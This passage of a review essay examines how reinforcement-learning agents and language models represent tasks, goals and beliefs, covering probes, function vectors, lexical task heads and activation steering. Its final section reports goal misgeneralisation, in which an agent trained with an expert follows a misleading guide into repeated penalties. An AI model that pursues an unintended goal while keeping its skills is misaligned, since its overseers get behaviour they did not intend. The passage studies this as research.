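Their explanation is that a large random network mixes each new result into its memory in a slightly different way, so almost every history leaves a unique trace. A flexible probe can then learn which traces go with which counts. The memory contains the counts in the sense that a full list of results contains its totals, but the probe does the adding.

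Even in a trained agent, a probe's success doesn't show that the agent estimates which task it is in. A probe could identify the better box about 80% of the time from the memory of the simple agent that remembers only which box to open next, and that agent makes no such estimate. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the information may be in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

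To show that an agent uses a variable, an experimenter has to change the variable and find that behaviour changes in the way its supposed content predicts. The proposed transplant between a robot's episodes would be a test of this kind. The implants were a step towards such a test, because they put a chosen belief into the network and measured its output.

### Training a network to predict as well as to earn

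*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a second training objective brings a network's internal state closer to the ideal belief. The plain agent is a version of RL², in which training for reward shapes the whole network. In the predictive agent, a recurrent network learns to predict the next observation and reward, and training for reward shapes only a small policy network that takes the result as input. This resembles Humplik and colleagues' separate belief network but doesn't need labels for the true task. In both agents, the history passes through a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units, called the bottleneck, before reaching the part that chooses actions.

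One of their tasks, Tiger, has two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10 for finding treasure, and opening the other gives a penalty of 100 for finding a tiger. The agent can also listen, at a penalty of 1, for a report of which side the tiger is on. The report is correct 80% of the time in the easier version and 70% in the harder one. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than about 91% sure that it hides the treasure. With 80% accuracy, the agent passes that threshold once it has two more reports for one side than for the other, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. With 70% accuracy, it needs a lead of three. In another version, the tiger has a 10% chance of changing sides at each step.

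In the cart task, the agent moves along a track towards a hidden goal at one end or the other. Its only clue is the reward, a noisy measure of its distance from the goal. Kuo and colleagues also used a bandit with two machines and an "oracle" bandit with eleven. In the oracle bandit, one of the first ten machines gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount reveals which machine gives 5.

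The table shows the errors, in hundredths, from translating between each agent's bottleneck and the ideal belief. Lower is better, and the plain agent's figure comes first.

| Task | From bottleneck to belief | From belief to bottleneck | Which agents earned close to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine bandit | 5.41 / 1.77 | 5.38 / 0.81 | Both |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 / 0.31 | 8.04 / 2.92 | Both |
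| Moving tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 / 0.10 | 6.27 / 1.78 | Both |
| Hidden-goal cart | 2.35 / 0.24 | 30.51 / 13.16 | Both |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 / 0.08 | 51.29 / 2.33 | Predictive agent only |

On the first four tasks, the plain agent earned about as much as the predictive agent, even though its match was poorer in at least one direction. On Tiger, decoding alone could mislead, because a probe could read the tiger's probable location from the plain agent at least as accurately as from the predictive agent. The plain agent's match was poorer only in the other direction, from belief to bottleneck, which suggests that its bottleneck also varied between histories that should lead to the same belief.

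The two-machine bandit shows a different pattern. Decoding the counts from the plain agent's bottleneck worked fairly poorly, but decoding them from the recurrent layer just before it was more accurate, with an error of 1.19. This is probably because the recurrent layer carries the memory forward, so the bottleneck needs to pass on only what matters for choosing the next action and estimating future reward. An agent about to pull the left machine doesn't need exact counts for both. The predictive agent's bottleneck needs more detail because it also has to support a forecast of the next action's outcome.

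This fits the third view quite well. Training for reward kept what helped the plain agent choose its next action. A compact task belief appeared when the designers trained for prediction, but only at the bottleneck. On the two-machine bandit, the predictive agent's recurrent layer was further from the ideal belief than the plain agent's, with an error of 21.37 against 11.43 in the direction from belief to network.

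A poor internal state matters more when the agent has to seek out information. In the oracle bandit, an agent that tries machines at random until it finds the good one earns an average undiscounted reward of 14.4 over the six pulls of an episode. An agent that pulls the eleventh machine first and uses the information it gives earns 25.55. The plain agent learned to pull the eleventh machine first but didn't use the information consistently.

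Kuo and colleagues also trained both agents on the moving tiger task with 70% accuracy and tested them at 80%. The predictive agent scored −15.9 and the plain one −25.6. They attribute the predictive agent's higher score to better representations, though training for prediction may also have helped in some other way.

The cart task is useful for asking whether any of these states is a goal. The designers call the hidden end of the track the goal, but they compare the bottleneck with the *probability* that the goal is at a particular end. The aim of getting close to the goal is the same in every episode, so the network doesn't need a variable for that aim. If retraining only the small policy network could make the cart keep away from the goal, that would show that the same belief can serve a different aim. The new aim would be in the policy network's weights, not in an internal state.

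### A map and a reward

In a maze, an agent that knows where the reward is may still not know how to get there, so it could store the map and the reward's location separately. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied this in small three-layer transformers. They gave each transformer a record of random exploration that listed, for each step, the place, the action, the place it led to and the reward. They then gave it a current place and trained it to name the best action. As with Laskin and colleagues' transformer, the training penalised wrong actions and did not directly maximise reward.

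One set of tasks used an open 5 × 5 grid with the reward in a different square each time. The other used a branching maze with up to 127 places and the reward at the end of a branch. The transformer received each place as a list of ten numbers that changed from task to task, so it couldn't recognize places from earlier tasks. In the grid, it did almost as well as possible after seeing the reward once. It also found shortcuts in over 60% of tests, often through squares it had never visited, while a random policy found them in 2%.

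Fang and Rajan then looked for signs of the two standard methods of reinforcement learning. *Model-free* methods learn how valuable each place or action is, while *model-based* methods plan a route using knowledge of where actions lead. In the branching maze, a probe could decode a place's value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide an agent through the whole maze. In the grid, the decoded values followed the straight-line distance to the reward more closely than they followed the available moves.

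The transformer still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its access, at the moment of choice, to memories from the middle of the route. This did not fit the idea that it planned a route when it chose an action either, because such planning should require memories of the places along the way.

Under the proposed explanation, the transformer solves the grid task by joining neighbouring memories into a flat map, working out the direction from the current square to the reward, and moving that way. Probes could decode both position and direction by the second layer. Blocking that layer's access to memories near the current square or near the reward made the transformer's choices worse, while blocking the same access in the first or third layer had little effect.

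The branching maze allows a simpler strategy. The best move from most places is back towards the entrance. The agent should turn left or right only at six junctions, all on the path from the entrance to the reward. The transformer appears to mark the memories that lie on this path. If the current place appears in a marked memory, the transformer uses that memory to choose which way to turn. Otherwise, it goes back towards the entrance. The transformer's choices were unaffected when Fang and Rajan gave its last layer access to only the marked memories of the current place, but got worse when the layer had access to only unmarked memories.

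Fang and Rajan conclude that neither strategy is model-free or model-based in the usual sense. This seems right about the moment of choice, but marking a path backwards from the reward is a familiar way to plan. The transformer seems to do this while it processes its memories and to store the results in them. An agent may therefore plan at other times even if researchers find no planning at the moment of choice.

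In the grid task, the transformer's internal map is partly separate from its representation of the reward. The map's layout hardly changed when Fang and Rajan removed the reward. The internal states for rewarded squares were also similar across grids, wherever the reward was, so the transformer may have a general marker for a rewarded place. However, by the second layer, individual memories also contained the direction to the reward, so changing the destination might require changing many memories rather than just one variable.

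The separation is weaker in the branching maze, where the reward had more influence on the layout and the marks depend on the reward's location. If the reward moved, the transformer would have to mark a new path. The marks are therefore more like directions to one place than a destination that the agent could combine with any map.

An agent that simply heads towards the reward would probably get stuck behind a wall, but these grids had no walls. The evidence that the agent uses this strategy is also indirect, because blocking memories shows which ones the transformer needs but not that it uses the decoded direction. An experimenter could test this by rotating the direction inside the network by 90 degrees and checking whether the agent turns.

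### A language model that is told its goal

When an agent is told its goal, researchers know what to look for inside it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square one move at a time on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The prompt showed the whole grid as text. The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference.

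Objects that had nothing to do with its instructions also influenced where the model went. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

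Probes were trained to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. On 11 × 11 grids, the better type of probe was right about 76% of the time and a simpler, linear one 39%. The better probe recognised between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess was, on average, less than two squares from the goal.

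Decoding the goal square's location is weaker evidence that the model aims to reach the square than it may seem, because a model told to *avoid* the square would also need to represent its location. A better test would give the model both instructions on the same grids and look for an internal difference that predicts whether it approaches the square or stays away. The probes also had no category for keys, so they can't show whether the model represented a useless key as something to reach.

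Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but chance alone would produce a fair amount of agreement, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good on an open grid.

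Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using the model's activity before reasoning and 66.5% using its activity afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The activity before reasoning was more useful for predicting the first five moves together, but the probe still got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes tend to keep the same general direction. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from representing the layout of the grid and towards representing the next move.

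### Changing the state instead of reading it

Arghal and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments with *activation patching*, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another. They used pairs of grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. If the copied activity controls where the model is heading, the model's moves should change to suit the grid the activity was copied from.

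Copying a single layer's activity at the end of the prompt, where the probes had worked, had no useful effect. The model's moves changed only when Arghal and colleagues copied every layer at once, and only at the text for the grid squares or immediately before the action. So the probes could read the goal's location in places where changing the activity didn't change the model's moves. This may be because the model can use the grid in its prompt at any time and doesn't depend on one stored copy.

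The successful patches don't isolate a goal either. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid squares is close to showing it a different grid, and a patch that replaces everything just before the action may only copy in the move the model had already chosen in the other run.

The causal evidence is better for small recurrent networks. When Kuo and colleagues converted the ideal belief into a bottleneck state and let the rest of the network act on it, the network earned close to the ideal agent's reward on the easier tasks. On the moving tiger task with 80% accuracy, the gap from the ideal agent's reward was almost the same for the plain agent (0.0201) as for the predictive one (0.0199). The extra variation in the plain agent's bottleneck therefore made little difference to its performance, and the belief was enough to guide its actions.

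These experiments are close to the transplant test described earlier, but they use states calculated from an ideal belief rather than states the network formed in another episode. Fang and Rajan's main interventions blocked access to memories without replacing them. Arghal and colleagues did copy a model's own activity between runs, but the model had already seen the goal in its prompt.

The predictive agent's inferred task would be hard to transplant on its own. The agent's policy network receives only the bottleneck, which must therefore contain the cart's position as well as the belief about the goal. Copying the bottleneck from another episode would change both. An experimenter could avoid this by choosing moments in two episodes when the carts are in the same place but the agents have opposite beliefs, and looking only at the next move. If the cart immediately turned towards the other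 end, that would be good evidence that the transplanted belief controls its direction. Similar transplants are easier in language models, where researchers have copied the internal state for a simple word task, such as giving a word's opposite, from one prompt into another.

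## Whether instructions and examples produce the same task representation in language models

A language model can be told to give opposites by an instruction, such as "give the opposite of each word", or can infer the task from examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small". Either way, it should answer "up" with "down". Word tasks like this allow the most direct comparison between a stated task and an inferred one, because the same model does the same task with the same weights, and only the source of the task differs. If both prompts produced the same internal state, and that state controlled the answer, it would support the view that an inferred task guides the model's answers as an instruction does.

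### Extracting a task from examples

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed the method that later comparisons build on. They looked for the task in a model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-J, the smallest model they tested, has 448 heads. Their method has five steps:

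1. Run the model on many prompts that each show several examples of one task and end with a new word. Keep the prompts it answers correctly, record each head's output at the last position before the answer, and average that output over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". The examples no longer show a consistent task, and the model does worse.
3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer. Do this for every head and average the scores over all the tasks.
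4. Take the heads with the highest scores (ten in GPT-J) and add up their average outputs for one task. The total is the *function vector* for that task.
5. Give the model a new word with no examples, add the vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, and see whether it does the task.

In symbols, the function vector for task t is:

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t)

Here ā(h, t) is the average output of head h on prompts for task t, and the sum runs over the chosen heads. Shuffling the answers leaves the prompt's words and layout the same, so a head scores well only if it carries information about how the words are related.

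On six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right with no examples and 57.5% with the function vector. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers. The choice of heads mattered a great deal, since GPT-J got only 9.5% right when Todd and colleagues instead added the model's average internal state at one layer.

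The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an opposite of x 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% with it.

This resembles the proposed transplant between a robot's episodes, since a state formed in one context redirects behaviour in another. The vector is an average over prompts about many different words, so it can't contain the answer "down". The model has to produce that answer from what it has learned about "up". The task can therefore change while what the model has learned about words stays the same, as in the argument from retasking. Todd and colleagues say that the vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. As evidence, they found that adding the vector in the late layers, where little processing remains, has much less effect.

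If adding a vector produces a behaviour, the vector is enough to cause it, but the model may not normally rely on that vector. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) provides some evidence of such reliance. It concludes that the heads behind function vectors are mainly responsible for performance on prompts with examples, and that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, matter less. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform the task without examples.

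### Extracting a task from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to instructions. They showed a large model examples of each task and had it write short and long instructions for smaller models, then kept the five that worked best for each task and model. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text of about the same length and probability that gave no information about the task: a string of unrelated words, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for a different task.

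They tested 12 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on 50 tasks. In the best models, adding vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%. The written instructions themselves worked better. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 8% of answers right with no instruction and an average of 85% with its five best instructions.

Davidson and colleagues then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for examples with the 20 highest-scoring for instructions. The two sets shared 7 heads in both versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 4 in both versions of the 8-billion-parameter one. That overlap is small if the task has one representation, but larger than chance would produce. The models have 672 and 1,024 heads respectively, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average.

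They also built mixed vectors by finding heads with one kind of prompt and recording those heads' outputs on the other kind. Every mixed vector did worse than the ordinary ones, though the drop in performance was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples. If the model handled both kinds of prompt with one mechanism, it should matter little which kind they used to find the heads.

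Adding both ordinary vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention rather than from extra information.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that models use different but partly overlapping mechanisms for instructions and examples, but their figure may understate the overlap. In the four main Llama models, the top 20 attention heads for examples had on average two to five times as much effect on the answer as the top 20 for instructions. The instructed task seems to be spread over more heads, each with a small effect, so which of them make the top 20 may depend partly on chance. The larger sets of heads could overlap heavily even if the top 20s did not.

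The instructions also did not always describe the same task as the examples. In one task, the model had to pick the concept from a list whose other words named objects, but one of the instructions was "Select the word that is not a noun". A model given that instruction may form a different representation simply because it has a different task.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) tests more directly whether the mechanisms are separable. Its method learns which attention heads to switch off so that a model can no longer use examples but can still follow instructions, or the reverse. The researchers learned the settings on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When turning singular nouns into plurals, the model was initially 98% accurate with either kind of prompt. Switching off the heads needed to follow instructions reduced accuracy to 0% with instructions, but only to 92% with examples. Switching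 off the heads needed to use examples reduced accuracy to 0% with examples, and also to 21% with instructions.

The first result is good evidence that the model can infer this task without some of the heads it needs to follow an instruction. The second result is much less clear. One reason may be that the instruction prompts also contained a single example, so losing the ability to use examples put the model at a disadvantage on those prompts too.

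Training history may explain part of the difference. A *base* model has learned only to predict text, while a *post-trained* one has also been trained to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. Davidson and colleagues extracted useful vectors from examples in both kinds of model, but vectors from instructions worked better in post-trained models. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, the instruction vectors improved after training on sample answers and again after training on people's preferences. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

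In three of the base models, vectors from the post-trained version raised accuracy almost to the level they reached in the post-trained model. A base model can therefore carry out an instructed task when given a suitable representation of it, even if it is worse at forming that representation itself. This suggests that instructions and examples may differ more in how the model identifies the task than in how it performs it.

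### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a different kind of representation and found much more sharing between instructions and examples. They used the *logit lens*, which converts an internal vector into the words the model would favour if it produced its answer directly from that vector. For some attention heads, these words describe the task rather than the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to name the capital of Japan, one head in layer 16 gives "cities" and "towns", whether the prompt is an instruction or a list of countries and capitals. When the task is to name the company that makes a product, the same head gives "companies".

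Yang and colleagues call these *lexical task heads*. A head counts as one for a given prompt if at least one of the ten words it promotes most is on a list they made for the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for opposites. It counts for a style of prompt if this happens in at least 10% of prompts in that style. They used 17 simple tasks and 13 models, and present their main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that model, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples.

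They also tested whether these heads affect the answer. They took the heads' average outputs from prompts that stated or demonstrated a task, scaled them, and put them into a prompt that gave no task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share some of the heads. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for about 10% to 90% of the model's performance.

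The range is wide, and Yang and colleagues accept that these heads are only part of the mechanism. The scaling factor also makes the figures harder to interpret, because multiplying an output may make it stronger than any the model would produce by itself. In a test with programming problems, a moderate factor made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but a larger one made it repeat the word "Python".

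Another difficulty is that some of the words describe the kind of answer rather than the task. "Cities" fits naming a country's capital and naming its largest city equally well. "Opposite" is better evidence, because it describes how the answer should relate to the question and would not itself be the answer for most words.

The heads also help explain some mistakes. One prompt gave two examples, Siri paired with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 paired with North Korea, and then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. Yang and colleagues wanted the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". The missile example fits both "name the maker" and "name the country". Prompts like this one activated the heads for naming the maker less, and those for naming the country more, than unambiguous prompts did.

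A task belief should shift in this way, but the same pattern would appear if two tasks competed to determine the answer and the model represented neither as more probable. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) adds that finding task information in a model's internal states doesn't show whether the examples identify a single task, or which parts of the intended task the model has picked up. The examples here didn't identify a single task, so "America" was a reasonable answer.

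### How both results can hold

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers, because the two groups measured different attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both groups tested, Yang and colleagues found little overlap between the lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
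| How they chose the heads | Effect on the probability of the correct answer | Words that describe the task |
| Which heads they compared | One set of 20 for all tasks | A separate set for each task |
| Overlap between instructions and examples | 4 or 7 heads out of 20 | 73% on average |
| Effect of adding the heads' outputs to a prompt with no task | Depends on which kind of prompt they came from | Similar for both kinds of prompt |

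The way Yang and colleagues chose heads also biases the result towards finding similarity. They counted a head for either style of prompt only if it produced words from the same list, so a head that represents the task differently for instructions and examples would probably not count. The 73% therefore describes the part of the task representation that is easy to put into words. It is still informative, because different heads could have produced the words for each style.

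These results may fit together if the model identifies the task in different ways and then converts it into a common form. Finding a task in a list of pairs requires comparing the pairs, while an instruction names the task, so processing in the early layers should differ. Later heads could then carry the same signal in both cases. The locations of the heads are compatible with this. In GPT-J, the function-vector heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, while most of the lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues list for Llama are in the middle or later layers. Davidson and colleagues also found that the heads shared by both kinds of prompt tend to be in later layers, and that their outputs are more alike there.

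The model may also carry the task along two routes at once, only one of which is common to both kinds of prompt. To decide between these accounts, an experimenter could add a function vector derived from examples to a prompt with no task, check whether the lexical task heads become active, and then block those heads. The same test could then be repeated with a vector derived from instructions. If blocking the heads removed most of the effect of both vectors, the two kinds of prompt would depend on a common later stage. If the vectors still worked, the lexical heads would be a second route. The experiment should include both tasks where the lexical heads recover little of the performance and tasks where they recover most of it, because the answer may differ between tasks.

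Neither account is enough to show which of the three views is right. The lexical task heads partly match the shared representation that the first view predicts, but the reward view is also compatible with one. Even under the third view, a network could share a mechanism because it would then need to store it only once.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

The overlap between heads shows where a model represents a task but gives little evidence about whether the model represents it as an inference that could be wrong. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies this by measuring how examples combine with a direct change to a model's internal state.

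Most of their experiments concern personas. The prompt first shows the model up to 128 questions answered in character, for instance as a narcissist or as someone who thinks life has no meaning. The model then reads another statement and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say that. The character's answer is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so the model can't match the character just by always agreeing.

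They also used *activation steering*. They averaged the model's internal state over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. While the model answered, they added this vector to its internal state, multiplied by a number m that set the strength. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

Their equation for the combined effect is:

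log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds that the persona applies, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to the model's answers. The term b represents the model's prior, its odds with no examples or steering. Steering adds a·m, which does not depend on N, so they treat it as a change to the prior. The last term is the evidence from the examples.

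Each reward from the left box in the two-box game multiplies the odds by 4, so these rewards fit the same equation with b = 0, α = 0 and γ = log 4. In the language models, α is greater than 0, so each additional example counts for less than the one before. An ideal agent would not discount later examples this way if each were independent evidence about the persona, so the models resemble a Bayesian agent in form but do not match an ideal one.

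If b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5 (invented numbers), the log odds are the square root of the number of examples, minus 6, plus any steering. Without steering, the odds start at about 400 to 1 against the persona and become even after 36 examples. If steering adds 2, the odds become even after 16 examples, and if it subtracts 2, after 64.

The probability of an answer that fits the persona rises along an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grows. Without steering, it is about 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The log odds change smoothly, but the probability changes fastest near 50%. A small amount of steering can therefore change the probability a lot when it is already near 50%, but very little when it is close to 0% or 100%.

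Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also tested two similarly sized models from the Qwen and Gemma families. For Llama, they fitted the equation to some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at strengths they had left out. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities over five personas. They also predicted the number of examples needed to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97. The pattern also appeared when the model had to learn scrambled labels for the tone of financial news.

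These predictions are impressive for an equation with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. The omitted strengths came from the same persona and mostly lay between strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had used for fitting, and the equation describes average behaviour rather than individual answers. All the examples in each prompt also supported the persona. A stricter test of belief would include examples that count against the persona and check whether the odds fall by the predicted amount.

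The theory has exceptions too. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and in Llama its effect became unpredictable when the steering was very strong. Vectors computed from prompts with several examples also worked less well than vectors computed from a single question, and the researchers could not explain why.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their lexical task heads may be one place where models accumulate this evidence. As they added examples to a prompt, more of these heads became active and their outputs grew stronger, and in 14 of the 17 tasks this was associated with higher accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it leads to a prediction. If an instruction is just strong evidence about the task, a prompt with enough examples to provide equally strong evidence should activate the heads about as strongly as the instruction does.

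### A change of prior or a change of preference?

An internal direction that acts like a change of prior could represent either a belief or a goal, because the equation fits a change of preference equally well. As with the two agents that chose between A and B, a preference can produce the same choice as a belief. In the standard model of noisy choice, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their scores, so a fixed increase in preference for one option shifts the log odds exactly as a change of prior would. A high correlation between the equation's predictions and the language model's answers therefore cannot show whether the prior or the preference changed.

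Language models make this harder to settle because they learn to predict text. A model that predicts a narcissist is speaking gives a narcissist's answers. The state that represents who is speaking also determines what the model says, so it responds to evidence like a belief and directs behaviour like a goal. The tally in the two-box game also did both.

A variant of the earlier test could distinguish a change in the model's prior about who wrote the examples from a change in its preferences. An experimenter could steer the model towards a persona and ask it two questions about the same examples: what it would say itself, as in the usual test, and which of two described people wrote them. A change of prior should shift both answers by a similar amount in log odds, while a change of preference should shift only what the model says about itself. Steering might shift both for some other reason,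 such as making every mention of narcissism more likely, so the experimenter would also need questions that mention the persona but have nothing to do with the examples.

The result would also be relevant to function vectors. Researchers add them to a model's state in the same way as steering vectors, so a function vector could act as strong evidence for a task, as a preference for doing it, or as a trigger for a procedure that involves neither.

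### One answer and a series of actions

Even a complete answer to these questions would be about a simple kind of goal. A model can name a word's opposite in one step, without checking whether it has succeeded, trying another approach after a failure, or giving up something now to get more later. A goal representation in the full sense determines which outcome an agent works towards as its situation changes, while a function vector determines only how the model responds to a word.

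*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* found that function vectors usually worked only when researchers extracted them from the colon just before an answer. A model that forms a task representation just before it answers may have nothing that corresponds to holding a goal between answers, although it can always read the task again from its prompt.

Some of the experiments involved slightly more complex tasks. The heads for Python affected a whole program, and Yang and colleagues recovered 12% to 50% of performance on two-stage tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a certain park. Todd and colleagues could sometimes add function vectors to make the model do a more complex task, which is a limited form of the compositionality that Abel and Ho expect of goals.

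A simple further test could check whether a transplanted task combines with new knowledge. The prompt could say that a country has just moved its capital and then end with the country's name, with no instruction. If the function vector for capitals makes the model give the new city, the task can use new information in the prompt. If the model still gives the old city, the vector may only trigger a stored association between two names, much as the rat with a habit keeps going to where the water used to be.

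## What agents do when reward, demonstration and instruction disagree

Reward, demonstration and instruction usually agree during training. Following a good demonstration or a correct instruction leads to reward, so an agent can do well by relying on any one of the three. Its behaviour shows which one it was using only when an experimenter makes them disagree. The best-documented case in reinforcement learning is an agent that learned its tasks by following an expert.

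### Learning an order from an expert

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The correct order is a cycle that changes at random between episodes, and the agent can follow it in either direction. The agent always gains 1 point for the first sphere it visits. After that, it gains 1 for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each incorrect one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in 12. The agent observes its own rewards, so it could in principle find the order by trial and error.

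During training, an expert bot that knows the order appears and disappears within each episode. The agent is rewarded only for its own visits, not for following the expert, although a separate objective trains its recurrent network to predict where the expert is. The agent learned to follow the expert and to repeat the route after the expert had gone. In 1,000 trials, every cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown. Both directions earn the same reward, so this is strong evidence that the agent got the order from the expert.

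This looks like task inference from a demonstration. The order is the hidden task, and the agent picks it up within one episode while its weights stay fixed. But Bhoopchand and colleagues also show individual episodes in which the expert is absent or wrong:

| What the guide does | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Stays away for the whole episode | Fails to solve the task |
| Shows the right order, then disappears | Keeps to the right order |
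| Shows a wrong order, then disappears | Keeps to the wrong order |
| Shows the right order, then switches to a wrong one | Follows the guide into the wrong order |

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same agent more systematically in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They paired it with an "anti-expert" that always goes to an incorrect next sphere and never disappears, and ran each pairing 100 times in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. The tested agent steered skilfully around obstacles but followed the anti-expert into one penalty after another, and did far worse than a random policy.

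Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal, in this case imitating the demonstration. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of ability. But their definition of a goal requires only that an observer can view the behaviour as performing some task well, and they say explicitly that the agent need not represent a goal internally.

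### How many penalties should be enough?

An agent that has met only good experts has good reason to trust a guide. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the failure unsurprising for this reason. They say training builds approximately Bayes-optimal learning from others into the network. The agent may therefore have been reasoning well from misleading experience.

The agent that fully trusted the message "left" could keep opening an empty box because an empty left box was always possible in the Left task. The sphere rewards have no such randomness, so if the guide's order is right, an agent that copies it exactly never receives a penalty. An agent that was certain of both the guide and its own copying would therefore consider a penalty impossible. If it received one, Bayes' rule would give no answer, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

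A more realistic agent would allow for its own mistakes. Suppose it has an independent 5% chance of entering the wrong sphere each time it follows a good guide, and initially puts the odds of a bad guide at one in a million (both numbers are invented). Following a bad guide always brings a penalty, so each penalty multiplies the odds of a bad guide by 20. After five penalties, a bad guide is about three times as likely as a good one. If the starting odds were one in a thousand, three penalties would be enough to make a bad guide more likely than a good one.

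The penalties also show the right order. Five spheres have 12 possible cycles, ignoring direction. A penalty for going from red to blue means red and blue are not neighbours, which leaves 6 cycles. If the agent follows the guide to a third sphere and gets another penalty, 2 are left. A third penalty, at a fourth sphere, leaves only the correct one. An agent that knew the rules and copied accurately could work out the whole order from a bad guide by the time its score reached −2.

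The agent may never have learned to use rewards as evidence about the order, because following a guide always worked in training. This is a simpler explanation than trust in the guide, which would have to be close to absolute to justify following it for a whole episode. The agent's failure when alone also supports it. An agent that trained only on four spheres in a small, flat world eventually learned to test orders for itself and stopped needing the expert, so the network design is not the obstacle. When training kept getting harder, the agent never reached that stage.

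This also makes it less certain that "goal misgeneralisation" is the right label. Shah and colleagues use it only for agents that have the abilities the intended goal requires. This agent could reach any sphere, but it may not have been able to search for an order, which the intended goal required once the guide was wrong.

### What the bad guide means for the three views

"Follow the guide" describes the agent's constant aim better than any particular order does. When the guide switched from a right order to a wrong one, the agent abandoned an order that was earning points, so if the order was a goal, the guide could replace it at any time. The view that an inferred task is a goal does fit the agent's keeping to a wrong order after the guide left, since an instruction would also have persisted.

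It is also unclear whether the agent remembered an order or, as Bhoopchand and colleagues point out, a path through the world. To find out which, they suggest moving the spheres at the moment the expert disappears. An agent that had learned the order would visit the same colours in their new places, while one that had learned a path would go to where the spheres used to be.

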